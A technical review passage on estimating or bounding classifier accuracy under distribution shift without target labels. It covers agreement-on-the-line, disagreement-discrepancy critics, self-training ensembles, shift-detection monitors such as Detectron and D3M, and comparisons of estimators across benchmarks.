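Baek and colleagues see the method's main advantage as a built-in check that the confidence-based estimators lack. They argue that if target agreement is a linear function of source agreement, accuracy should follow the same line. If the relationship is not linear, a user knows not to trust the estimate.

The check relies on a pattern observed across benchmarks and isn't guaranteed to hold, because agreement depends only on the inputs. If the labels change but the inputs don't, accuracy can change while agreement stays the same.

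Orthogonal shifts cause the same problem even when the labelling rule is fixed. Adding a third feature, $x_3$, to the earlier two-feature example can show this. The label is the sign of $x_1+x_2$ everywhere, $x_1$ and $x_3$ are independent standard normal variables, and $x_2$ is always zero in the source data. Each classifier ignores $x_2$ and, because training is imperfect, puts some weight $c$ on the irrelevant $x_3$, so it predicts the sign of $x_1+cx_3$. The value of $c$ differs between classifiers.

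If $x_2$ varies in the target data while $x_1$ and $x_3$ keep their joint distribution, every pair of classifiers agrees exactly as often on target as on source. The agreement line therefore has a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and an $R^2$ of 1, and both ALine estimators predict no change in accuracy. The table shows the true accuracy for two kinds of variation in $x_2$.

| Weight $c$ on $x_3$ | Source accuracy and ALine estimate (%) | Target accuracy if $x_2$ is an independent standard normal (%) | Target accuracy if $x_2=x_3$ (%) |
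|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.8 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 0.5 | 85.2 | 71.8 | 89.8 |
| 1 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 100 |

When $x_2$ is independent, the estimate for the best classifier is 22 points too high. When $x_2=x_3$, the order of the classifiers reverses, because weight on $x_3$ happens to make up for the missing weight on $x_2$. The check gives a perfect result in both cases.

Baek and colleagues would not expect the lines to match for linear classifiers like these. The question is whether neural networks avoid the problem, and under what conditions.

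### Theory for random features

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, answer part of this for a simplified two-layer network. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and only the second layer is trained. The model predicts a number, so they measure error and disagreement as mean squared differences. Inputs are Gaussian, and the shift changes their covariance. They ask whether models of different widths lie on a line.

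The answer depends on what the two models have in common. In the first case, each model's width exceeds the number of training examples, and training includes no penalty on large weights (regularisation).

- If the models have different random first layers, their target disagreement is an exact linear function of their source disagreement, whether or not they share training data.
- If the models share their first layer and differ only in training data, there is no line.

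Adding regularisation to models with different first layers makes the exact line approximate, and the possible deviation grows with the strength of the regularisation. When the models' width is less than the number of training examples, the line disappears.

Lee and colleagues prove that even where the exact disagreement line exists, its intercept can differ from the error line's. The slopes are the same, which supports Baek and colleagues' second property. For models that share their training data, the disagreement line passes through the origin, while the error line's intercept depends partly on label noise. An estimate based on the disagreement line would then be wrong by the same amount for every model. The theory concerns squared error in regression, so it doesn't directly contradict the matching intercepts that Baek and colleagues found for classifiers on the probit scale.

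Lee and colleagues also trained random-features models on two-class versions of real image datasets. Disagreement lay on a line for corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17. Error showed no clear line, especially on Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues attribute this to concept shift, a change in the probability of each label given the input, which does not affect disagreement.

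This is the reverse of Baek and colleagues' result for Camelyon17. Agreement among their networks had an $R^2$ of 0.226, so the check correctly indicated that an estimate would be unreliable. With random-features models and tissue slides from the same collection, the check would have passed even though error followed no clear line. The check's reliability therefore depends on the models as well as the shift.

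### Fine-tuned foundation models

Developers now often briefly fine-tune a foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on very broad data. Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, asked whether models fine-tuned this way still differ enough for the method to work. They made each set of models by repeatedly fine-tuning a single foundation model, varying either the final layer's random starting weights, the order of the training data, or which random 10% of the data each model was trained on.

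For image classifiers built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, source and target agreement had a strong linear relationship whether the models differed in starting weights, data order or data subset. But the agreement line matched the accuracy line only when the starting weights differed. With shuffled data or different subsets, it lay close to the diagonal, where target agreement equals source agreement, so ALine estimates that accuracy has barely fallen. Language models showed the same pattern in milder form.

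The table gives ALine-D's mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the true value, so an estimate of 60% for a true accuracy of 50% is off by 20%. The CIFAR-10-C column is for linear classifiers on fixed CLIP features, and the others are for fully fine-tuned small language models, GPT-2 and OPT. The Amazon and Reddit columns cover question answering on unfamiliar kinds of text, and the SNLI column covers judging whether one sentence follows from another.

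| What differs between models | CIFAR-10-C | Amazon | Reddit | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer's starting weights | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the training data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

The gap was far larger on Office-Home. For classifiers trained on product photographs, ALine-S was off by 14% with different starting weights and by 110% with shuffled data.

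Saxena and colleagues don't give a theory of why the starting weights matter, but the linear argument about orthogonal shifts suggests one. Linear classifiers that start with the same weights stay identical outside the training span, so they agree too often on target inputs that vary there. Different starting weights produce some disagreement, but the argument doesn't explain why it should be the right amount. Saxena and colleagues found matching lines over a range of learning rates and batch sizes, so the match doesn't depend on one particular setting.

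A high $R^2$ is therefore not enough for the check. A user also has to know how the models came to differ, because an agreement line close to the diagonal could mean either that the shift is harmless or that the models are too similar.

The threshold for a good linear fit also has to be strict. Saxena and colleagues reported shifts with an agreement $R^2$ of 0.95 or less separately from their main comparison. On CIFAR-100 images blurred as if through glass, $R^2$ was 0.93, but ALine-D was off by 66% and Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) by 25%. But the estimate can still be accurate when the fit is poor. On Camelyon17, with an $R^2$ of 0.59, ALine-S was off by only 6.4%, about the same as ATC.

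Another way to get varied models is to start from different foundation models. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned eleven language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and found that their accuracies lay on one line and their agreements lay on nearly the same line. Mixing foundation models is less likely to work for images, where models pretrained on different collections can have different accuracy lines. Saxena and colleagues also found that agreement did not reliably predict accuracy when they used pretrained models without fine-tuning.

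### Inverted lines

Models that do better on source data sometimes do worse on target data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such cases in several real datasets. They point out that researchers who choose models by source accuracy, as is common, will miss the best models for the target in these cases.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one set of conditions that produces the reversal. They flipped some training labels at random and coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, then trained networks to tell whether a digit was below five. They continued training until the networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The target data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Source and target accuracy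 rose together when there was little label noise, but with more noise, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose.

They found the same reversal in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images. In this dataset the region predicted the label, and they added label noise with probability 0.5. The relationship stayed positive without the noise, or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels, so a spurious feature alone was not enough to invert the line.

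Their explanation is that a model can memorise a wrong label by putting small weights on nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the true class. Those weights do little harm on source, but a shift in the nuisance features can make their effects add up. Suppose a linear model uses $k$ nuisance features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. Let the shift push against these weights with an average strength of at least $g$ per unit of weight and a random spread of $\sigma$ in each feature. If $C$ is the largest score the model gives to any input it assigns to the positive class, and $C$ is at most $k\tau g$, then the shift changes its prediction on each such input with probability at least

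$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(k\tau g-C)^2}{2k\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

With $\tau=M=0.1$, $g=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=2$, this is 22% for 50 nuisance features and 99% for 100. More training data can make the problem worse, because at the same rate of label noise a larger dataset has more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations, larger noisy datasets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

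In this failure, models give weight to directions that don't matter, whereas in the orthogonal-shift examples they give no weight to a new direction that does. The experiments compare only accuracies, so they don't show whether agreement would also follow the inverted line. If it did, a user would see a negative slope and ALine could still work. If agreement still followed a rising line, as in the example with $x_2=x_3$, the check would pass and ALine would rank the models in the wrong order.

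Inverted lines may be rare in published results partly because of the choice of benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy-on-the-line disappears under those conditions. Accuracy-on-the-line still holds on most of the leading datasets they audited, which suggests that those datasets lack harmful changes in spurious correlations. The check's good record on such datasets is therefore weak evidence about shifts that include those changes. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to find better test cases.

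A line fitted to a whole dataset can also hide subsets where the trend reverses. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches target sets for examples on which higher source accuracy predicts lower target accuracy. In widely used benchmarks, the subsets it found sometimes made up more than half of the target data. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT's LIDS research laboratory, describes a case in which chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest.

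A search for inversions will find some by chance in any large dataset, but the subsets were semantically coherent, so chance is less likely to explain all of them. ALine could estimate accuracy well for the hospital as a whole and badly for those patients. A user can fit a separate agreement line for any group identifiable from the inputs or patient records, but finding out which groups are inverted requires labels.

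## Bounding error by searching for a model that disagrees

Agreement-on-the-line corrects the disagreement that a set of trained models happens to show. Another approach is to train a model specifically to disagree with the classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, call such a model a critic. They use it to estimate how often, in the worst case, a plausible alternative labelling could disagree with the classifier on target data while matching it on source data. If even the best critic can't disagree with the classifier much more often on target than on source, the classifier's error has probably not risen much. The method gives an upper bound on the error instead of a point estimate.

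### Deriving the bound

The disagreement discrepancy between a classifier $f$ and a critic $g$ is their disagreement on target minus their disagreement on source:

$$\Delta(f,g)=P_T\big(f(x)\neq g(x)\big)-P_S\big(f(x)\neq g(x)\big)$$

Suppose that one true labelling $y^*$ applies to both distributions, which is covariate shift without label noise. The error of $f$ is then its disagreement with $y^*$. If $e_S$ and $e_T$ are its errors on source and target,

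$$e_T=e_S+(e_T-e_S)=e_S+\Delta(f,y^*)$$

This is exact, but nobody can measure $\Delta(f,y^*)$ without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic $g$ to have as large a discrepancy as possible, and assume that the true labelling's is no larger:

$$\Delta(f,y^*)\le\Delta(f,g)\quad\Rightarrow\quad e_T\le e_S+\Delta(f,g)$$

The last step allows for sampling error. With $n_S$ labelled source inputs and $n_T$ unlabelled target inputs, all held out from training, each target input adds 0 or $1/n_T$ to the estimate of the right-hand side. Each source input adds $-1/n_S$, 0 or $1/n_S$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of such independent terms is likely to stray from its mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

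$$e_T\le\hat e_S+\hat\Delta(f,g)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

where hats mark values measured on the samples. Suppose a classifier has a source error of 10%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 38% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 35 points, so the error is at most 45% before the sampling term. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and $\delta=0.01$, that term adds 3.4 points. With 68 target inputs, as in some of the BREEDS tests, it adds at least 18.

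### Training the critic

A count of disagreements doesn't change smoothly with the critic's weights, so training needs a smooth substitute. On source inputs, Rosenfeld and Garg use cross-entropy loss with the classifier's own predictions as labels, which rewards agreement. On target inputs, their disagreement loss compares the critic's logit for the classifier's predicted class with the average of its other logits. The loss is large when that logit is above the average and approaches zero as it falls far below it. Rosenfeld and Garg train critics from several starting points and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

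*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that with more than two classes, minimising this loss may not maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data. Suppose there are ten classes, and some inputs are 1.5 times as common on target as on source. Disagreeing on these inputs would raise the discrepancy, but the critic that minimises the loss agrees on them. The resulting bound can be too low.

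Their replacement loss is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's predicted class. Marchant and colleagues' proof that minimising this loss always maximises the discrepancy has a gap, because it assumes that a critic agrees with the classifier only when $p$ is above 50%, which is true only with two classes. In the ten-class example, the total loss is lowest at $p=40\%$. If the other nine classes share the remaining 60% equally, the predicted class is still the critic's top choice, so the critic agrees. If one other class gets all 60%, the critic disagrees. Both critics have the same loss, so minimising it can produce the critic that disagrees but doesn't guarantee it. The new loss still did better in practice, finding the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model.

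### What the assumption requires

The critics are linear, meaning each one's logits are weighted sums of either the features before the classifier's final layer or the classifier's own logits. The true labelling doesn't have to be linear, because the assumption only requires the trained critic's discrepancy to be at least as large as the true labelling's. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the assumption is reasonable because nobody chose the true labelling to make this classifier fail, whereas training optimises the critic to do that.

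They also point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The assumption is therefore as circular as the calibration assumption behind the Generalization Disagreement Equality (GDE). Its advantage is that we can work out when it is likely to fail.

In the earlier two-feature example, the bound is valid but loose. The true label is the sign of $x_1+x_2$, but $x_2$ is always zero on source, so the classifier predicts the sign of $x_1$. A critic with access to both features can predict the sign of $x_1+cx_2$. For any $c$, it agrees with the classifier on every source input, and as $c$ grows, its disagreement on target approaches 50%. The bound on the error is therefore 50%, which holds however much $x_2$ varies and however much it affects the label. When $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 1, the true error is 25%, or zero if the label doesn't depend on $x_2$.

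Now suppose the critic receives only the classifier's logits. Their distribution is the same on source and target, so every critic has a discrepancy of zero. The bound is then 0%, although the true error is 25%. A critic can exploit only the input directions that its features retain, whether or not the classifier uses them.

Older bounds are usually too loose to be useful. H-divergence measures how well a classifier from a chosen family can tell source inputs from target inputs. After a visible shift, some classifier in the family can often do so perfectly, and the bound then allows an error of 100%. A refinement, HΔH-divergence, uses the pair of classifiers in the family whose disagreement changes most from source to target. In the two-feature example, the signs of $x_1+cx_2$ and $x_1-cx_2$ always agree on source but disagree on nearly all target inputs when $c$ is large, so this bound is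 also 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg get 50% because they require one of the pair to be the classifier in use.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets: the four BREEDS tasks, satellite images and tissue slides from WILDS, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Office-Home, DomainNet (photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art) and VisDA (computer-generated objects as source, real images as target). They trained models in the ordinary way and with four methods that also learn from unlabelled target images. Two of those methods, DANN and CDAN, are domain-adversarial, which means they train the features so that a second network can't tell source from target. The table uses $\delta=0.01$, and its MAE is computed as if the bound were an estimate.

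| Critic's input | Bound held, domain-adversarial (%) | Bound held, other training (%) | MAE, domain-adversarial (points) | MAE, other training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| Logits | 75.0 | 98.9 | 9.4 | 15.0 |
| Logits, no sampling term | 41.7 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the bound's failures on domain-adversarial features. A critic with a large discrepancy could be used to tell source from target, by guessing "source" wherever it agrees with the classifier and "target" elsewhere. This guess is right with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$, or 67.5% for a discrepancy of 35 points. Training that makes source and target hard to tell apart therefore removes the critics that the bound needs, but the classifier can still be wrong on target. When Marchant and colleagues repeated the tests, the bound failed for 13 domain-adversarial models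 with the original loss and 6 with their own.

The logit bound trades tightness for reliability. With other training, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) had an MAE of 6.7 points, less than half that of the logit bound, but it overestimated accuracy on 70% of shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried lowering ATC's estimates by a fixed amount, chosen on other labelled datasets to make 95% of them safe. This raised its MAE to 15.0 points, the same as the logit bound's, and made 94.4% of its estimates safe. The corrected ATC therefore failed about as often as the bound, but its remaining overestimates averaged almost 9 points, compared with 0.1 for the bound.

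The sampling term accounts for much of the bound's success. Without it, the logit bound failed on about a quarter of the shifts with other training, by 7.2 points on average. The term allows for unlucky samples, but it can also compensate for a critic that is too weak, and the coverage figures don't separate the two effects.

Rosenfeld and Garg therefore used the target labels to check the assumption directly. Excluding domain-adversarial models and shifts with fewer than 500 target inputs, they could confirm it with near certainty in 55.7% of cases using features and 25.7% using logits. The remaining cases were inconclusive.

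*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) argues that the critic is too pessimistic where source and target inputs overlap, because the loss pushes it to agree with the original classifier on source inputs and disagree with it on similar target inputs. *ODD* trains another classifier to tell the two distributions apart, and gives less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. This assumes that the original classifier's mistakes within the overlap contribute no more to its target error than to its source error. With logits and without domain-adversarial training, *ODD* reduced the MAE from 15.3 points to 11.9, but the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, further below the promised 99%.

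Marchant and colleagues' loss has the opposite effect, since it encourages more disagreement in the overlap. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, where the true error was 32.0%, their loss gave a bound of 76.9% and the original loss gave 47.9%. They also altered target images to push the true error above the bound. In one run on CIFAR-10.1, altering half the images raised the error from 9.3% to 35.7%, but the bounds hardly changed, ending at 28.5% with their loss and 20.2% with the original. Such alterations violate the assumption that nobody chose the data to defeat the classifier.

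### Self-training ensembles

An earlier method builds up disagreement in rounds. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, set out to estimate accuracy and also identify the individual inputs that a classifier gets wrong:

1. Train an ensemble on the labelled source data.
2. Mark every target input on which the ensemble's majority vote differs from the classifier's prediction as a suspected error.
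3. Use the majority vote as a pseudo-label for each suspected error. Train the ensemble further on the source data and, with a small weight, on these pseudo-labelled inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually for five rounds in all. The share of target inputs left unmarked is the estimated accuracy.

Training on the suspected errors can make the ensemble more accurate on similar inputs, which exposes further mistakes. Chen and colleagues prove that the final estimate is close to the true accuracy if three conditions hold in every round:

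- The ensemble's members are rarely wrong on inputs that the classifier gets right.
- They mostly disagree with the classifier on the errors already marked.
- On the classifier's other errors, they are either right with high probability or often disagree with one another.

The conditions place no explicit limit on the shift, but checking the first and third requires target labels. Chen and colleagues checked the conditions for a shift from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds. The members were wrong on at most 3.4% of the inputs that the classifier got right, and agreed with it on at most 0.7% of the marked inputs. On the unmarked errors where members weren't reliably right, two members disagreed at least 26.6% of the time.

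An orthogonal shift can break the third condition. In the two-feature example, members trained from zero weights all predict the sign of $x_1$, as the classifier does. The first round marks no errors, so later rounds have no marked errors to train on and the accuracy estimate stays at 100%. A critic with access to $x_2$ avoids this because its loss rewards disagreement on target inputs from the start.

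Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of ensemble on 59 pairs of source and target datasets. One kind starts its members from different random weights. The other uses domain-adversarial training to match source and target features, and takes its members from successive stages of one training run. The table gives each method's MAE in points for standard networks. Proxy Risk is an older method that trains a single model, also with matched features, to disagree with the classifier.

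| Target data | AC | Proxy Risk | Random starts | Matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in other styles | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office-31 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wildlife cameras | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Matching features gave the lowest error on four of the five groups. The exception was the wildlife photographs, where class frequencies differ between source and target, so matching the overall distribution of features can align one species with another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the better ensemble requires some prior knowledge of the data. On digits and corrupted images, ensembles that varied only in their random starts had errors of about 15 points, so variety among the members was not enough.

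### Monitoring deployed models

A monitor only has to raise an alarm when a model starts to fail, which is easier than estimating its accuracy. Detectron, the test from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trains other models, called critics, to disagree with the deployed model on a new batch while still fitting the source labels. It raises an alarm if the critics disagree with the deployed model more than they would on a batch of source data. Marchant and colleagues tried their loss in Detectron on heart disease records with five levels of severity. With batches of ten patients, the chance that a shifted batch scored higher than an unshifted one rose from 82% to 91%.

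Detectron needs a new round of training for every batch and access to the original training data, which can be a problem when the data are private medical records. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor that needs neither. The model's final layer produces a distribution over logits instead of fixed values. For each input in a batch, D3M samples a set of logits, converts them to probabilities and draws a class at random according to those probabilities. It records how often the drawn classes differ from the model's usual predictions, repeats this many times and keeps the highest rate. It raises an alarm if that rate is above the 90th percentile of the rates for source batches.

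The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that each monitor flagged, in tests where the shift was known to reduce accuracy.

| Target data | Detectron, 10 inputs | D3M, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 24 | 38 | 82 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 37 | 40 | 83 | 74 |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 97 | 89 | 96 | 99 |

D3M did about as well as Detectron overall, but its results on heart disease varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points for 10 inputs and 33 for 50. Its random draws also make it similar to a confidence monitor. The chance that a class drawn from the model's probabilities differs from the predicted class is one minus the predicted class's probability, so the average disagreement rate is one minus a form of mean confidence. D3M doesn't train its samples to disagree on the new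 batch, so it would miss a shift that leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, as in the two-feature example.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. When they trained the model on records from before 2018 and ran it on later ones, its performance hardly changed and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and ran it on data that included other ages, its performance fell and D3M detected the change. The other monitors detected it too, so D3M's main advantage in this test was fewer false alarms on the later records.

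## How the estimators compare on shared benchmarks

Most of the early comparisons come from the three 2022 papers that introduced Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), agreement-on-the-line and Projection Norm. In each paper, the new method did best in most of the tests. But the papers use different models, shifts and ways of scoring estimators, so a method's rank in one paper doesn't reliably predict its rank in another.

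### Three comparisons from 2022

Garg and colleagues kept the model type fixed and varied the target data. They trained a DenseNet-121 network on most of the image datasets and a DistilBERT language model on the text, and averaged the results over four training runs. The table gives MAE in points after temperature scaling on source data. ATC uses negative entropy as its score, and "disagreement" is the Generalization Disagreement Equality (GDE) estimate from two separately trained models.

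| Target data | AC | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| Satellite images | 12.84 | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.59 |

Disagreement did about as well as DoC on the three image tasks but was off by nearly 18 points on the reviews and 16.7 points on a second text dataset of online comments. Both models in each text pair started from the same pretrained DistilBERT, which may have led them to make the same mistakes. Shared pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because disagreement was off by 24.4 points on handwritten digits, where the networks were small and had no pretraining.

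Baek and colleagues instead took one target set at a time and averaged over 50 networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for most other shifts. For AC, DoC and ATC, they reported the better of the results before and after temperature scaling. This slightly favours those three methods, since a user without target labels couldn't tell which result was better.

| Target data | AC | DoC | Disagreement | ATC | ALine-D |
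|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.51 | 3.87 | 5.98 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| ImageNetV2 | 66.2 | 11.50 | 6.70 | 1.14 | 2.06 |
| Satellite images | 2.89 | 2.60 | 8.99 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides | 13.30 | 13.57 | 6.79 | 11.93 | 5.47 |
| Wildlife cameras | 4.46 | 5.02 | 7.35 | 12.12 | 4.95 |

ATC did worse than plain disagreement on the tissue slides and had the largest error of any estimator on the wildlife photographs. ALine-D had the lowest error on seven of the ten shifts in the full comparison. It also used more information, because it estimates each network's accuracy from the predictions of all the networks.

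AC's error of 66.2 points on ImageNetV2 is probably a calculation mistake. Applying the softmax twice would produce an error this large, because with 1,000 classes it leaves every confidence below 0.3%. AC would then predict an accuracy near zero, so its error would roughly equal the networks' target accuracy, putting that at about 66.2%. Confidence would also hardly change between source and target, so DoC would predict the source accuracy, and its error of 11.5 points would put that accuracy at about 77.7%. The accuracy line that Baek and colleagues fitted for this shift maps 77.7% to 66.0%, which is close to the 66.2% inferred from AC's error.

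Yu and colleagues scored the estimators by correlation, since Projection Norm doesn't return an accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the average $R^2$ over three networks was 0.972 for Projection Norm, 0.939 for ATC, 0.928 for disagreement and 0.916 for AC. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models on language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the averages fell to 0.603 for Projection Norm, 0.522 for ATC, 0.409 for disagreement and 0.505 for AC. The ranking also depended on the network. With a VGG11 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ATC had an $R^2$ of 0.931 and Projection Norm 0.891.

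Baek and colleagues later repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a ResNet-18 and found that the two methods performed almost equally, with an $R^2$ of 0.974 for ALine-D and 0.973 for Projection Norm. ALine-D needed the predictions of 29 other networks to reach its score.

### Why the rankings change

The satellite images appear in both tables, but AC is off by 12.8 points in one and 2.9 in the other. The difference is larger for wildlife photographs, where AC's error is 4.5 points in Baek and colleagues' tests and 38.8 in the tests that Chen and colleagues ran for their self-training ensembles. AC's error is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so it depends heavily on how the developers trained and calibrated the model. A single AC figure for a dataset therefore reflects the particular networks tested as much as the estimator.

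Baek and colleagues found that ATC generally could not predict the accuracy of networks that do badly on the target data, while ALine-D predicted accuracy equally well for good and bad networks. Their collection of 150 networks likely includes more weak ones than a benchmark built on one or two standard architectures, which probably helps explain why ATC looks stronger in Garg and colleagues' tests.

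ATC's results also depend on which score it uses. Switching from negative entropy to confidence roughly halves its error on corrupted ImageNet images but raises it from 11.4 to 14.5 points on the new Living-17 subpopulations. The choice of score can't explain ATC's poor result on Camelyon17, because that task has only two classes, and with two classes both scores give identical estimates.

The size of an estimator's lead depends on the mix of shifts in the benchmark. AC, DoC and ATC are within a point of one another on Amazon reviews, but AC and ATC are nearly 15 points apart on Living-17. On a benchmark made mostly of mild shifts, the three would look about equally accurate.

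Finally, an estimator can have a high $R^2$ and still a large MAE, because correlation does not penalize a constant bias. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, AC has an average $R^2$ of 0.916 in Yu and colleagues' tests. In Garg and colleagues' tests on the same kind of data, which used different networks, it is off by 13.1 points even after temperature scaling.

### Large errors are mostly overestimates

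If a model's accuracy is 20%, an estimate can be at most 20 points too low but up to 80 points too high. Any very large error on a failing model must therefore be an overestimate. Estimators could avoid such errors if they were accurate on failing models, but in most tests they are not.

In Yu and colleagues' plots, AC and ATC tend to underestimate the true error once it passes 40%. Zang and colleagues likewise report that AC overestimates a radar detector's performance when new echoes differ from the training data. In Garg and colleagues' tests on Nonliving-26, replacing familiar subpopulations with new ones raised DoC's estimation error from 15.6 to 29.3 points and ATC's from 10.3 to 18.3.

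Averaging error over a benchmark can hide a failure on a severe shift. Suppose an estimator is off by 2 points on nine mild shifts and by 40 on one severe shift. Its MAE is 5.8 points, which would look respectable in either table above, but it fails on the only shift where a warning was needed.

### Adding the spread of predictions

Work since the 2022 comparisons has added new scores and harder tests. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, from October 2025, compares twelve scores computed from the prediction matrix, which holds the model's softmax probabilities, with a row for each target input and a column for each class. Confidence measures how concentrated each row is, and dispersity measures how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. Dispersity adds information because a model under shift may confidently assign most inputs to a few classes.

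The nuclear norm combines the two. It is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in different perpendicular directions. For a matrix $P$ with $n$ inputs and $k$ classes, the scaled score is

$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

With ten classes and a large target set, a model that is fully confident and spreads its predictions evenly across the classes gets a score of 1. A model that is fully confident but puts every input in the same class gets $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. A model that gives every class a probability of 10% on every input gets 0.1. AC would estimate 100% accuracy in both fully confident cases.

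MaNo (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) averages the fourth powers of the probabilities and takes the fourth root. When the model's outputs are close to uniform on average, MaNo replaces the exponential in the softmax with the approximation $1+z+z^2/2$. The score is higher when rows are more concentrated, regardless of which class they favour, so it can't distinguish the two fully confident cases either.

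The study tests each score on one model across many datasets (the rows marked $R^2$) and on many models with a single dataset (the rows marked $\rho$).

| Test | Measure | AC | ATC | MaNo | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over four groups of datasets | $R^2$ | 0.863 | 0.891 | 0.882 | 0.984 |
| ImageNet with simulated 3D effects | $R^2$ | 0.956 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.975 |
| ImageNet-C, ConvNeXt network | $R^2$ | 0.543 | 0.409 | 0.391 | 0.967 |
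| CIFAR-10.1 | $\rho$ | 0.833 | 0.992 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | $\rho$ | 0.049 | 0.220 | 0.186 | 0.939 |
| Camelyon17 | $\rho$ | 0.192 | 0.111 | 0.175 | 0.772 |

ATC is the best of these four scores on the simulated 3D effects and on CIFAR-10.1, where it ranks 65 networks almost perfectly. It is nearly useless for ranking networks on noisy images or on the tissue slides of Camelyon17. The nuclear norm is less often the best score on easy shifts, but it never does this badly. The difference on Camelyon17 may arise because a network that labels nearly every slide healthy would get a low nuclear norm however confident it was.

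The nuclear norm assumes that classes are about equally frequent. If there are two classes and 90% of the target inputs belong to one of them, a perfect, fully confident model scores 0.89 instead of 1, as if it had made mistakes. The study tested this by making some ImageNet-C classes rarer than others. The nuclear norm stayed reliable while the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as frequent as the most common one, and became less reliable below that. AC and DoC kept a strong correlation with accuracy at every level of imbalance, so the ranking of the methods changes again.

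The nuclear norm also depends only on the model's outputs. In the earlier two-feature example, where a new feature changes the labels but not the outputs, it would stay the same while accuracy fell.

The scores are not themselves accuracies, so the study fits a line from score to accuracy on synthetic corruptions and checks whether natural datasets fall near it. They do for the nuclear norm. For other scores, the line tended to underestimate accuracy on the harder natural datasets, although estimates are usually too high. A line fitted on corruptions corrects for the overconfidence that corruptions cause, so it can overcorrect when another kind of shift causes less overconfidence.

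### Chest X-rays

Hospitals often care less about accuracy than about how many sick patients a model misses. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) extended ATC and DoC to cover such measures. They fit separate thresholds or corrections for the model's positive and negative predictions to estimate how often each kind is right.

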